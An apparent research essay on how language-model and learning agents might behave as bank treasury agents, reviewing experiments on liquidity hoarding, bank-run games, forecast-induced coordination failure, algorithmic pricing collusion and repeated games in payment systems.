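A language model that plays a bank's cash manager tends to hold money back, even when the chance of needing it is tiny. Aldasoro and Desai found this in 2025 when they gave three short scenarios to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. They consider the behaviour prudent, and for a single bank it often is. But each test involved only one bank, and payments could stall if every bank made the same choices.

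The researchers ran each scenario ten times, each in a fresh session so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. They repeated the key scenarios on GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, and got consistent results. Slides from a February 2025 workshop, *Gen AI in payments* (Desai, Jones and Nasari, 2026), describe the same three tests on an earlier reasoning model.

### Two small payments and a possible urgent one

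In the first scenario, the bank holds $10 and has two $1 payments in its queue, and an urgent $10 payment may come up in the next period. The prompt doesn't mention costs, incoming payments or the rules of the payment system. The researchers asked o3 what it would do in the first period, and it held back both small payments in all ten runs.

Replacing "urgent" with "important", "priority", "time-sensitive" or "high delay cost" made no difference. Scaling the amounts up to thousands, millions or billions of dollars made no difference either. The researchers then gave the urgent payment a probability and lowered it in steps from 50 to 0.1 per cent.

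Whether it makes sense to hold the money back depends on what delay costs. If the bank sends both small payments, it has only $8 left and can't make the urgent payment. If it holds them, it delays $2 for certain to avoid a probability p of delaying $10. Holding back is therefore cheaper only if

cost of delaying an urgent dollar ÷ cost of delaying an ordinary dollar > 1/(5p).

The table sets this minimum ratio beside what o3 did.

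| Chance of an urgent payment | Runs in which o3 held back both payments | Minimum ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 of 10 | 2 |
| 1% | 10 of 10 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 40 |
| 0.25% | 9 of 10 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 7 of 10 | 200 |

At 0.5 per cent, the bank would delay its small payments on 200 days to protect one urgent payment. That could be right if missing the urgent payment would be a disaster, but the prompt gave no costs, so o3 could not calculate whether the delays were justified. Aldasoro and Desai describe the model's recommendations as calibrated, but this one stayed the same as the risk fell from 50 to 0.5 per cent, which looks more like a rule of thumb about keeping a reserve.

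The learning agents in the Bank of Canada's study had to learn from their costs whether holding money back was worthwhile. o3 held money back on the first morning, when its prompt described only the job and one possible emergency. It might have decided differently if the prompt had also mentioned customers waiting for their money.

### Waiting for a likely payment

In the second scenario, the bank again has $10, with payments of $1 and $2 in its queue. There is a 90 per cent chance that $2 will come in during the same period, and a 50 per cent chance of an urgent $10 payment in the next.

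In nine of ten runs, o3 sent the $1 payment and held the $2 one, and in the other it held both. Aldasoro and Desai call the usual answer not fully optimal because it neither keeps all the money nor takes the full risk. Sending only the $2 payment would have been better, because it pays out twice as much at the same risk. The bank would have $9 left after sending $1, or $8 after sending $2, and in either case it could make the urgent payment only if the incoming $2 arrived.

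The model's caution was also inconsistent. When the researchers cut the chance of incoming money to 10 per cent, o3 still sent the $1 payment, leaving the bank with a 45 per cent chance of being short when an urgent payment came up, although in the first scenario it had held back $1 payments to avoid a 0.5 per cent risk. It occasionally sent $2 when the chance of incoming money rose above 90 per cent, and sent both payments only when the chance of an urgent one fell below 1 per cent.

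A safer plan is to wait for the other bank's $2 before sending the $2 payment, so that the bank always has $10 available. o3 leaned this way, answering that it would hold the payment until it saw whether the money came. But if the other bank has the same plan, both will wait and neither will pay.

### Posting less when money is likely to come in

In the third scenario, the bank decides how much liquidity to post before the day begins, at a cost of 1.5 per cent. It has to pay $5 in the first period and has a 90 per cent chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment in the second. Delay costs 1 per cent on the first payment and 1.5 per cent on the urgent one. The bank has a 99 per cent chance of receiving $5 in each of these two periods. In the third period the bank must borrow whatever it still needs, at more than 1.5 per cent.

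o3 posted $5 in eight of ten runs and more in the other two. Five dollars is the cheapest choice if the bank can use incoming money in the period in which it arrives. The bank will pay out at most $15 and can expect to receive $10, so it needs $5 of its own. Posting this costs about 8 cents on average, including the small risk that money doesn't arrive. Posting nothing would cost at least 13 cents, and posting $10 would cost 15.

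The model's reasoning was weaker than its answer. The summary of that reasoning covers only the case where neither incoming payment arrives, and gives the risk as 0.045 per cent. But one missing payment would leave the bank short for the urgent $10 payment, and the chance of that is about 1.8 per cent.

o3 posted less when the researchers raised the probability of incoming money, and more when they made the urgent payment more likely. Without any training in payments, it was relying on other banks' liquidity to reduce its own costs.

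### Harder scenarios and a form to fill in

The number of runs with the usual answer fell from ten to nine to eight as the scenarios became more complex. With only ten runs of each scenario, this could easily be chance, although all the deviations were towards more caution. The effect on other banks would depend on the kind of caution, because delaying an extra payment deprives them of money, whereas posting extra liquidity makes more available to the system.

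Aldasoro and Desai also tested the model at the operator level, where software carries out set procedures by itself. They wrote a multiple-choice online form for ChatGPT's agent mode, which can open web pages and fill them in. The early questions resembled the three scenarios. The last ones described unusual payment instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sends between $1 million and $5 million. For these, the agent could choose to process, defer, verify or flag the payment.

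The agent completed the form in one go and tended to refer possible fraud or operational problems to a person. The researchers describe its answers as generally fast and logically consistent but don't report a score. Referring suspicious cases to staff is useful but would do little to prevent hoarding, because an ordinary payment delayed by a few hours doesn't look suspicious.

### Other banks as fixed probabilities

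In all these tests, the other banks exist only as probabilities in the prompt. A 90 per cent chance of receiving $2 stays at 90 per cent whatever o3 does. In a real RTGS system, that chance depends on what the other banks decide, and they are also guessing what this bank will do.

Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that their agent considered "solely its own private costs and risks". In a later summary, they call for simulations with several agents before anyone deploys such software across a payment system. *Strategic Interactions of AI Agents in Payment Systems* (Danisman, Desai and three colleagues, 2026) appears to begin this work. Desai was due to present it in June at the Bundesbank's *International Conference on Payments and Securities Settlement* (2026). The paper's results do not appear to be public.

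### An illustration: two banks with the same forecast

This hypothetical example uses prices close to those in the third scenario. Banks A and B owe each other $10. At dawn, each decides whether to post $10, which costs 15 cents. Each forecasts a 90 per cent chance that the other's payment will arrive in the morning.

A bank that posts nothing can still pay in the morning, at no cost, if the other bank's money arrives. If it doesn't arrive, the delay costs the bank 10 cents and borrowing in the afternoon costs another 20. The expected cost of posting nothing is therefore 10 per cent of 30 cents, or 3 cents. This is less than 15 cents, so both banks post nothing.

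Neither bank then has any money, and neither pays in the morning. Each ends up spending 30 cents, twice what posting would have cost. The forecast might have been accurate for months while only one bank relied on it, but it failed once both did.

A more accurate forecasting model wouldn't solve this. If q is the forecast probability that money will arrive, posting nothing looks cheaper when

(1 − q) × 30 < 15, or q > 50%.

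If the banks share a forecast above 50 per cent, neither posts anything and no money arrives, but if it is below 50 per cent, both post and both payments arrive. The banks would do better with different forecasts. If A expected nothing until it had paid, and B was certain A's money would come, A would post $10 and pay B, and B would use that money to pay A. Both forecasts would be right, and the banks would spend 15 cents between them instead of 60, though A would bear all of it.

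When both agents post nothing, both lose, but this isn't an equilibrium because either could save 15 cents by posting. The failure would last only if the agents didn't learn from it.

Aldasoro and Desai's results don't settle what o3 would do in this example. In their third scenario, o3 posted exactly the amount the bank would still be short if all the expected money came in. Here that amount is zero. But o3 said it chose the amount to cover the first payment, and by that reasoning it would post $10 here.

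The first scenario can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose A and B each have $10, each owe the other two $1 payments, and may each have an urgent $10 payment to someone else in the next period. If both send their small payments, each gets $2 back and still has $10 for the urgent payment. If both delay the small payments, as o3 did, they gain no protection.

In this case, the banks' expectations are self-fulfilling. A bank that expects the other to hold back has good reason to do the same, so the delay can persist even if both agents learn. Holding back is prudent for one bank but becomes hoarding when every bank does it. Similarly, posting nothing in the earlier example was an attempt to free ride that failed because no other bank had posted anything.

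### A forecast that failed on the road

In an experiment about traffic, a group of language-model agents did get stuck after receiving the same forecast. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents repeatedly choose between two identical roads. Each agent was a separate call to a small GPT model. The travel time on a road, in minutes, was

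20 + 80 × the share of drivers who chose it,

so an even split gave everyone a journey of 60 minutes.

When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the agents split fairly evenly between the two roads and their journeys averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a warning that many drivers would probably see the message and switch to that road. About 96 per cent of the agents crowded onto the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. An agent that switched alone could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26. Each agent saw its own travel times for the previous five days, yet none of the ten groups stopped crowding onto one road within 100 rounds.

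Treasury agents might therefore leave a bad forecast uncorrected for many days. But the result depended on the model. Agents built on Claude Haiku and Gemini also shifted away from the recommended road, but they didn't lock onto the other one. The GPT model with its reasoning mode on didn't fully lock in either, and Aldasoro and Desai's agents were all reasoning models. Groups of people given the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split.

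Giving the agents different information worked better. In groups of 20, the average was 65 minutes when five agents received the warning and the rest received the previous day's travel times, compared with 71 when all received the travel times and 95 when all received the warning.

The road game resembles the example in which both banks post nothing, because in both, each player does better by doing the opposite of what the others do. But a warning might do less harm in a payment system. If each bank's agent learned that the other had the same forecast and might also post nothing, both would probably post, and each would spend 15 cents instead of 30.

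### What treasuries use now

A forecasting tool predicts when money will come in, and a person or a set of rules then decides whether to send or hold payments. A release system sends or holds the payments itself. Forecasting tools can also be risky. In the example of the two banks, a shared forecast was enough to cause the failure, no matter who or what made the decision.

Banks already let software release small, non-urgent payments under fixed rules. A bank could connect an AI forecast to such rules without giving an AI agent control over payments. If the rules made the bank post less when the forecast was good, the bank would behave like A or B.

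The clearest reports from 2026 of AI acting alone concern corporate treasuries rather than banks. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Help Treasurers Move Faster* (2026) reports that agents are beginning to handle time-sensitive decisions autonomously. A month later, PYMNTS's *The CFO's Treasury Stack Is Learning to Move Money* (2026) described treasury software that is starting to move a company's cash as well as monitor it. Both are trade-press articles, and neither is evidence about how banks manage intraday liquidity.

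Companies' agents could still affect banks by changing when payment orders arrive. If many agents waited until the last moment to pay invoices, more orders would reach banks late in the day. A bank that paid early would then be less likely to receive money in return that morning. PYMNTS also suggests that agents could cause gridlock by delaying payments to preserve cash.

None of this shows how many banks have moved beyond fixed rules. The IMF's *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (2026) suggests that agents could change intraday liquidity patterns by optimising when payments go out, but this prediction doesn't measure how many banks use them. Payment records wouldn't tell us either, since they show when a bank paid but not whether a person or a program chose the time.

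## What happens when many language-model agents share a financial coordination problem?

Groups of language-model agents often fail at financial games in which everyone would do well if nobody panicked. In the broadest experiment so far, a simulated bank collapsed in 77 per cent of runs, although it never collapsed in runs with one of the models.

These games are about withdrawing or committing money, not about when to make payments. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have put several language-model agents into a game of payment timing or interbank liquidity. The closest payments tool is the simulator by See and colleagues, in which banks can delay payments strategically, but the user must program that behaviour and the demonstrations use no language models. Any conclusions about treasury agents are therefore inferences from similar games.

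### Three games with a shared pot of money

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, built three games in a framework they call FRAIL.

In the bank run, fifteen depositors have a total of 15 units in a bank. A depositor who withdraws gets 1.00 per unit, while one who stays to the end gets 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank has little cash, so it pays most withdrawals by selling long-term assets, which are worth 1.131 per unit at maturity but only 0.85 if sold early. The bank fails once withdrawals exceed 8.48 units, because its remaining assets no longer cover what it owes.

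The game lasts twelve rounds. In each round, every remaining depositor reads the bank's position from the end of the previous round and replies with a probability of withdrawing, from 0 to 100 per cent. The program then uses that probability to decide at random whether the depositor withdraws. Depositors can't communicate or see one another's individual choices, and they don't know how many rounds there are.

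In the debt game, eight creditors have each lent one unit to a borrower whose assets start to mature only in round 4 of 7. The loans come due in pairs, in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. A creditor whose loan is due can demand repayment or extend it for another round at 2 per cent interest. If both creditors in the first pair demand repayment, the borrower has to sell so many assets at a discount that it is left with 6.87 units to cover future claims of 6.89, and it defaults.

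In the crowdfunding game, 15 backers have one unit each, and a project needs 14 units to launch. Backers receive 1.15 per unit after the launch. Money they haven't pledged earns 3 per cent a round, while pledged money earns nothing, so each backer would like the others to pledge first. If the project hasn't launched after nine rounds, backers get their pledges back.

Fu and colleagues ran each game five times with each of seven models. Every participant in a run was a copy of the same model. The table shows how many of the five runs succeeded.

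| Model | Bank survived | Borrower repaid | Project launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Overall, 77 per cent of the bank-run games, 83 per cent of the debt games and 23 per cent of the crowdfunding games ended in failure, although no prompt told the agents to destabilise anything.

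Five runs per model is a small sample. A model that lost all five banks could have a true survival rate as high as 43 per cent, and one that saved all five could have a rate as low as 57 per cent. These ranges don't overlap, so DeepSeek probably behaves differently from the four models that lost every bank, but the gap between Qwen's one success and MiniMax's two is very weak evidence that those models differ.

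No model was steady in every game. DeepSeek saved every bank but lost every borrower, while Claude Sonnet 5 did best in the debt game but never launched a project. A bank that chose its treasury agent because it was steady in one game could badly misjudge how it would behave in another. Fu and colleagues also ran DeepSeek at low reasoning effort, because at the usual setting it often failed to finish reasoning within the limit, so its perfect score in saving banks may come from the setting rather than the model.

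Some features of the bank run made failure more likely, including its repeated rounds. A depositor that reports a 7 per cent chance of withdrawing in each round has a 58 per cent chance of leaving within twelve rounds. If all fifteen depositors did this, they would withdraw 8.7 units on average, enough to break the bank. Low reported probabilities can't be the whole explanation, though, because the average climbed towards 53 per cent.

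The prompt also instructed each model to simulate a depositor and included a reminder that heavy withdrawals may be a sign of risk. A model that interpreted this as a request to imitate a nervous person might have behaved differently if it had been managing money for a client. Fu and colleagues didn't run the games with people, so we can't tell from the failure rates whether language models panic more easily than human depositors.

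### Promises to stay

Fu and colleagues then gave the agents three ways to make binding promises. In the bank run, they worked as follows:

- **Paid commitments.** The bank offers chosen depositors a bonus for staying. A depositor who accepts can't withdraw for the agreed period, and the bank pays the bonus only if it survives.
- **Agreements.** The bank asks depositors to promise to stay, without payment. A depositor who signs can leave after giving one round's notice.
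- **Coalitions.** Depositors form a group themselves. Members can't withdraw, but they see who else has joined and how much money the group has committed, and they can vote to announce the total to outsiders. Leaving takes three rounds, and a member who leaves can't come back.

The other two games had equivalent versions. This table gives the percentage of runs that failed.

| Game | No promises | Paid commitments | Agreements | Coalitions |
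|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77 | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Debt | 83 | 49 | 37 | 43 |
| Crowdfunding | 23 | 3 | 14 | 14 |

Paying depositors was a weak way to keep them in the bank. The bank owes every bonus it promises, which brings it closer to insolvency, so it made few offers. Depositors committed 8.9 units on average under paid commitments, 10.2 under agreements and 11.9 under coalitions. In crowdfunding, payment produced the most launches, but they came at around round 3.3, no earlier than without payment. With coalitions, the average launch came in round 1.3.

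The coalitions succeeded partly because they limited how much depositors could withdraw. The bank fails only after losing 8.48 of its 15 units, so a run can't break it once depositors have locked in 6.52. In the first round alone, they committed an average of 6.35 units to coalitions. Among depositors who were still free to leave, the reported chance of withdrawing also stayed near 20 per cent, far below the level without promises. Agreements could have a similar effect on depositors who hadn't signed. One of them, a Claude depositor, put its chance of withdrawing at only 5 per cent, citing the 5.6 units that others had committed and the absence of withdrawals.

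Runs also succeeded more often when participants committed money early. Those in which they committed more than 45 per cent of the money within three rounds succeeded 82 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent when they committed 10 per cent or less. The second group includes all the runs in which promises weren't possible, which exaggerates the contrast. Without those runs, survival in the bank run still rose from 58 per cent at the lowest level of early commitment to 91 per cent at the highest. This doesn't prove that early promises caused the success, because a model that commits quickly might have stayed anyway.

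Members of a coalition could also see new commitments in the same round, while everyone else saw the bank's position a round late. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their design therefore doesn't separate the effect of a promise from the effect of better information. Coalitions also didn't help every model. GPT-5.6 Terra still lost all five banks, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost four.

### Identical investors with different expectations

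FRAIL's agents make a series of decisions as their situation changes, so it is hard to tell what each one expected of the others. In *Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied a simpler game with a single decision and read the agents' reasoning.

Their game has 50 investors in a fund, of whom 30 can choose whether to take their money out early. An investor who redeems gets 1. One who stays gets

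2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where W is the number of investors who redeem and θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. Each redemption reduces what the others get, because the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay for it. When θ is below 0.5, redeeming is better whatever the others do, and when it is above about 0.77, staying is better whatever they do. Between these values there are two equilibria, one in which all 30 redeem and one in which all 30 stay.

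DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, played all 30 investors in separate calls with the same prompt. Outside the middle range, every investor made the right choice. Inside it, some redeemed and others stayed. At θ = 0.55, for example, staying is better if at most 13 of the other 29 redeem. The agents worked out such cut-offs well, but they disagreed about what the others would do. Those that expected everyone to choose the better outcome stayed. Those that thought redeeming and staying equally likely, or that wanted to guard against the worst case, redeemed.

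An agent that knows exactly when early payment is worthwhile could fail in the same way. In the fee game, it would still have to guess whether the other bank will delay, because even a capable model can't calculate the answer. Copies of one model might guess differently. Some banks would then pay early and incur overdraft fees, while others waited and used the money they received from the early payers.

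The investors reasoned much more alike when Anand and colleagues gave each one a slightly different private estimate of θ instead of the true value. All of them then assumed the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some cut-off, and used the same kind of rule themselves. Even with this shared reasoning, 16 investors redeemed and 14 stayed when θ was 0.55 and the estimates were fairly imprecise. Banks also have private information, such as the payments in their own queues, so this version may be closer to a real payment system.

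Agents were also less likely to choose the equivalent of redeeming when the prompt described the choices as actions A and B, with no mention of a fund. Anand and colleagues suspect that talk of money makes language models more averse to risk. If so, this would affect treasury agents, whose instructions will always be about money.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests models on safety scenarios built on classic games, including stag hunts. Here too, the models varied widely in how often they chose the cooperative action, so they often failed to coordinate.

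### Learning agents that got burnt

Anand and colleagues also ran the fund game with Q-learning agents, which keep a running estimate of what each action earns. In the middle range, these agents all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when θ was higher, which is the risk-dominant outcome. If these agents learned the two-bank fee game the same way, they would pay early when F is less than 2D and wait when F is greater.

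The learning agents did much worse when the fund could default. In this version, θ is the probability that the investments pay off, and an investor who stays gets nothing if they don't. The average return is the same as before, and the language-model investors hardly changed their behaviour. But the learning agents kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.85. At θ = 0.8, they took a certain 1 when staying would have earned 1.6 on average if everyone had stayed.

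The cause is known as the hot stove effect. Each default lowers an agent's estimate of what staying earns. Once that estimate falls below 1, the agent stays only when it experiments, which it does less and less as training goes on. It therefore rarely gets the good results that would correct the estimate.

A treasury agent could learn to delay payments in this way. If another bank has a technical fault on a few of the mornings when the agent pays early, the agent incurs overdraft fees and may stop paying early before it learns how rare such faults are. The effect should be weaker than in the fund game, because an overdraft fee is a small loss. When Anand and colleagues made defaults less costly without changing the average return, the agents redeemed much less.

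### Depositors who read one another's posts

In the experiments described so far, agents could not write messages to one another in their own words. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) let them do so in a simulation of the American bank runs of March 2023. The simulation had three banks with 50 depositors each, modelled on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), First Republic and a safer regional bank. For each depositor, GPT-4.1 mini received the bank's finances, the share of depositors who had just withdrawn, and posts from connected depositors. It then chose whether to withdraw and could write a post.

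Rajan and Ruaño first compared the model with people in a laboratory experiment. The participants chose between a fragile bank with a high return and a safer one with a lower return, then decided whether to withdraw early. The model responded to risk roughly as people did. It moved towards the safer bank as the danger rose and withdrew early mainly when the danger was high, though its choices varied less than theirs. The comparison covers only the first round, before anyone has seen others withdraw, so it doesn't test the reaction to other people's withdrawals that drives a run.

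In the simulation, SVB failed first, First Republic followed and the regional bank survived, as happened in 2023. Whether First Republic failed depended largely on how strongly news of SVB's trouble affected its depositors. Rajan and Ruaño measure this with a spillover rate and place the tipping point near 0.10. They report that First Republic survived in most runs below that rate and failed in most runs above it, but the boundary seems less definite in their results. At a rate of 0.15, First Republic failed in 35 to 55 per cent of runs, depending on how closely the depositors were connected. It failed in 65 per cent of runs with no spillover when the connections were set to Rajan and Ruaño's estimates.

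This is weak evidence about language models in particular. The detailed results with language-model depositors come from a single run, and part of SVB's decline was scripted. The prompt also told depositors that they were more likely to withdraw if many others had just done so, which comes close to instructing them to join a bank run. When Rajan and Ruaño replaced the language model with a simple formula, the tipping point stayed the same.

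If a formula and a language model produce the same tipping point, how information travels between agents may matter more than how each agent thinks. Bank treasuries can notice signs of trouble when expected payments haven't arrived, rather than through social media posts.

### From runs to late payments

Withdrawing from a bank is similar to delaying a payment when the central bank charges for overdrafts. In FRAIL's bank run, a depositor who stays gains 11 cents per unit if the bank survives. If the bank fails just past its limit, those who stayed recover about 84 cents, 16 less than if they had withdrawn. A depositor making a single, final decision should therefore stay if it thinks the chance of failure is below about 41 per cent. In the fee game, with delay at 2 cents and the overdraft fee at 5, the corresponding threshold was 40 per cent. The thresholds are close by coincidence, but the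 reasoning is the same. Caution has a small, certain cost, while trusting is better only if others trust too, so one player's caution gives the others a reason to be cautious.

The comparison doesn't hold in the collateral game when liquidity costs more than delay, because banks then wait whether or not they trust one another. FRAIL's promises would also work less well. If B committed to paying at nine, A would have B's money and would still prefer to wait.

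Even under a fee, payments differ from bank runs in several ways, and the differences don't all point in the same direction.

In FRAIL, a depositor who has withdrawn never comes back, so each withdrawal permanently weakens the bank. A bank that delays a payment, however, still owes it that day. A treasury agent that held a payment at nine can send it at ten, and if it holds back 7 per cent of its payments each hour, most of those go out an hour later. This should make a complete breakdown much less likely than in the bank run, but it also gives delay milder consequences, which makes it a more tempting precaution.

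The crowdfunding game is a better guide to this kind of delay, because a backer who waits can still pledge in the next round and no one loses their pledge if a project fails. Without promises, most projects launched, but on average not until round 3.4. The group would have earned the most by launching in round 1. A payment system run by such agents might settle everything by the close and still run hours late every day, which a test that counted only failures would miss.

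Late payment also doesn't destroy an institution, as a bank run can. In a run, each withdrawal forces the bank to sell assets at a loss, which leaves less for everyone else and makes the next withdrawal more attractive. A late payment leaves other banks short of liquidity for a few hours but destroys no assets, so agents should have less reason to panic. But a collapse ends a run and gets everyone's attention, while late payment can go on for years without any event that forces banks to change.

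The same banks also deal with each other again the next day, whereas FRAIL's depositors play once. Repetition could make late payment less common, because a bank then has something to lose by paying late, or more common, because late payment can become a habit over time, as it did in many of the student groups.

Payments may be more fragile in two other respects. In FRAIL, a few withdrawals do no harm, since seven of the fifteen depositors can leave and the other eight still get their full return. In the student payment game, each late payer, starting with the first, cost every early payer 2. Also, a depositor that does nothing helps the bank survive, while a treasury agent that does nothing holds up payments.

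### Mixed models and easier settings

Every participant in a FRAIL run was a copy of the same model, whereas a country's banks would probably use several models between them. A mix of models might have saved many of FRAIL's banks, because seven depositors with one unit each can keep the bank solvent by staying, whatever the other eight do. DeepSeek's depositors might have stayed, although they might also have withdrawn once they saw others leaving.

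A steady minority would help less in a payment system. In the student game, two late payers out of five were enough to make early payment the worse choice for the other three. The steady agents would keep paying the fees while the others used their money, and an agent that tracked its costs would eventually stop paying early. Mixing models therefore helps only if most of them pay early.

Fu and colleagues also chose settings in which success was possible but failure was a real danger. The 77 per cent failure rate partly reflects those settings, so it can't serve as a forecast for payments. The debt game is especially easy to fail, because two impatient creditors out of eight are enough to make the borrower fail.

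Four of the models also played the games under easier and harder conditions, to test how much the settings mattered. In the easier bank run, assets earned more and the bank started with more cash. By the same arithmetic as before, it could lose about 11.5 of its 15 units before failing, instead of 8.48. Yet only 3 of 20 banks survived, compared with 1 of 20 for the same models in the original game. The finely balanced design therefore doesn't fully explain these models' failures. The four did not include DeepSeek or MiniMax, which had done best in the bank run. Under the harder conditions, no bank survived without promises, but coalitions saved 15 of 20.

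In the fee game, paying early is the dominant strategy when the fee is lower than the cost of delay. Anand and colleagues' language-model investors reliably recognised dominant strategies, so similar agents would probably pay promptly if they knew both costs. When the fee is higher, these experiments give little reason to expect language models to predict one another's choices well.

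## Would repeated dealings or a shared model lead agents to pay early?

The best reason to doubt that treasury agents would end in gridlock is that the same banks pay one another every working day. If a bank delays today to save a few cents, the others may delay tomorrow. That threat can make paying early cheaper, even in the prisoner's dilemma. In experiments, however, software agents have seldom cooperated because of such threats, and how much they cooperate varies greatly between models. If many banks used the same model, its first choices could push the whole system towards early or late payment.

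### Three cents today, two cents a day afterwards

In the collateral game, with C at 5 cents and D at 2 cents, each bank spends 5 cents a day if both pay early and 7 cents if both wait. Suppose both banks play grim trigger, a strategy in which each pays early until the other delays, and from then on always delays.

If A delays on Monday while B pays early, A spends 2 instead of 5 and gains 3. From Tuesday on, both banks wait and A spends 7 instead of 5, so it loses 2 every day. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how much A cares about later days. Let β, the discount factor, be the weight A gives to a cost tomorrow relative to the same cost today. A has no reason to delay if

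C − D ≤ βD + β²D + β³D + … = βD / (1 − β),

which simplifies to

β ≥ 1 − D/C.

Bech derives the same condition. In the example, the discount factor β must be at least 0.6. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, β from one day to the next is about 0.9999, so any real bank is patient enough. The threat would work even if delay cost only a five-thousandth as much as collateral.

A treasury agent may be much less patient than the bank that owns it. The learning agents in the Bank of Canada's study, for example, minimised the cost of a single day, so they could not have learned to pay early to avoid consequences on later days. A designer can change this by training the agent on costs over many days and letting it see how other banks have behaved.

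Patience makes early payment possible but doesn't guarantee it. If B always delays, A should delay too, so repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Bech compares grim trigger with permanent delay and finds that early payment is risk-dominant if β is above 2(C − D)/(2C − D), or 0.75 in the example. With a fee of 5, waiting was risk-dominant in the single-day game, but early payment becomes risk-dominant in the repeated game once β exceeds one third. Bech still thinks banks often need additional structure to solve the problem, and Buckle and Campbell, who wrote the Bank of England's paper on throughput rules, also doubt that repetition is enough.

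### Recognising a deliberate delay

B can only respond to a delay that it notices, but it doesn't have to notice quickly. If B takes k days to notice, A saves 3 cents on each of those days, and the condition becomes βᵏ ≥ 1 − D/C. With a discount factor of 0.9999, B could take years to notice and the condition would still hold.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If A's payment arrives at two in the afternoon, B sees only the time of arrival. It can't tell whether A held the payment back, A's customer ordered it late, A's systems failed, or A was waiting for money from C. Under grim trigger, one false alarm ends early payment for good. If something that looks like a deliberate delay happens on 1 per cent of days, the arrangement will last about 100 days on average.

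A milder response would work almost as well. If both banks wait for two days after a delay and then resume early payment, A gains 3 cents from the delay but then loses 4. The threat is credible because waiting is each bank's cheapest choice while the other waits. But B also loses 2 cents on each of those days, even though its customers have done nothing wrong.

The TARGET2 study described earlier suggests that banks run by people rarely use such threats. A treasury agent trained on its bank's payment records would therefore have few examples of retaliation to copy.

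### Pricing algorithms that learned to cooperate

The best-known evidence that learning agents can find such arrangements by themselves comes from research on prices. Two competing sellers face a similar dilemma, because each gains by undercutting the other, but both would earn more if they kept their prices high. Sellers' agents harm buyers when they cooperate, but the same behavior among banks' agents would help a payment system.

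Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning agents sell similar products. In each period, each agent chose one of 15 prices, using only the previous period's two prices as input. Each kept an estimate of what every price would earn after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. The agents chose at random at first and experimented less over time. The discount factor was 0.95.

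The researchers measured cooperation as

(profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 if the sellers act as a monopoly. In the main experiment, the agents reached 0.85 on average over 1,000 sessions.

The researchers then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. The other agent cut its price in response, and in most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. More than 95 per cent of the time, the forced cut lowered the profit of the agent that made it. Cooperation nearly disappeared when the agents had no memory, and fell to 0.16 when the discount factor was 0.35. Theory predicts both results, because agents need memory to punish a price cut and must value future profits for the threat of punishment to deter them.

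Adding sellers reduced cooperation to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. A payment system has many more members than that.

With typical settings, the agents' behavior also took about 850,000 periods to stabilize. At one decision per business day, that is 3,400 years, so treasury agents would have to learn in a simulation and then meet partners they had never trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners, cooperation fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. Further learning restored much of it in less than a tenth of the original time, but that still took thousands of periods.

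### High prices without effective threats

Later work confirms the high prices but casts doubt on the threats. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market, then switched off learning and examined how each agent would respond to different situations.

A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, much as in the original study. But an agent that planned the best possible series of prices against its partner could have raised its profit by 17.5 per cent on average. The agents also responded to a forced price increase much as they did to a cut, which would be odd if the response were a punishment for undercutting.

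In another test, the agents faced a programmed opponent that played grim trigger, cooperating until it was undercut and never again after that. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the agents had undercut it. When the agents were paired with partners from other training runs, their prices fell most of the way to the competitive level.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because the agents stopped experimenting before they had tried the more profitable moves. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes other learning agents that reached high prices even though they had too little memory to make threats. Conversely, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites research in which Q-learning agents that experimented enough did not collude.

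Treasury agents could fall into a habit of early payment in the same way, and keep it as long as none of them tried delaying. Another finding from pricing research suggests the habit would be fragile. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports work by Asker and colleagues in which algorithms that learned only from their own actions could keep prices near the monopoly level, while those that also calculated what other prices would have earned them ended up competing.

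A bank's agent can easily make the equivalent calculation. It knows when money came in and what its collateral cost, so even if it has never waited, it can work out that waiting would have saved 3 cents. Knowing this will lead it to delay unless it also predicts how the other banks would respond.

It is unclear how much of this applies outside the laboratory. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices. A study of German petrol stations provides some evidence, as pricing software raised margins only in markets with more than one station, but the study couldn't observe what the software had learned.

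### Language models in repeated games

Language models are trained on text about cooperation and retaliation before they are deployed, so they may need far less time to learn these behaviors. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two-player games with a fixed number of rounds. The models did well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which reward self-interest, but worse in games that require coordination.

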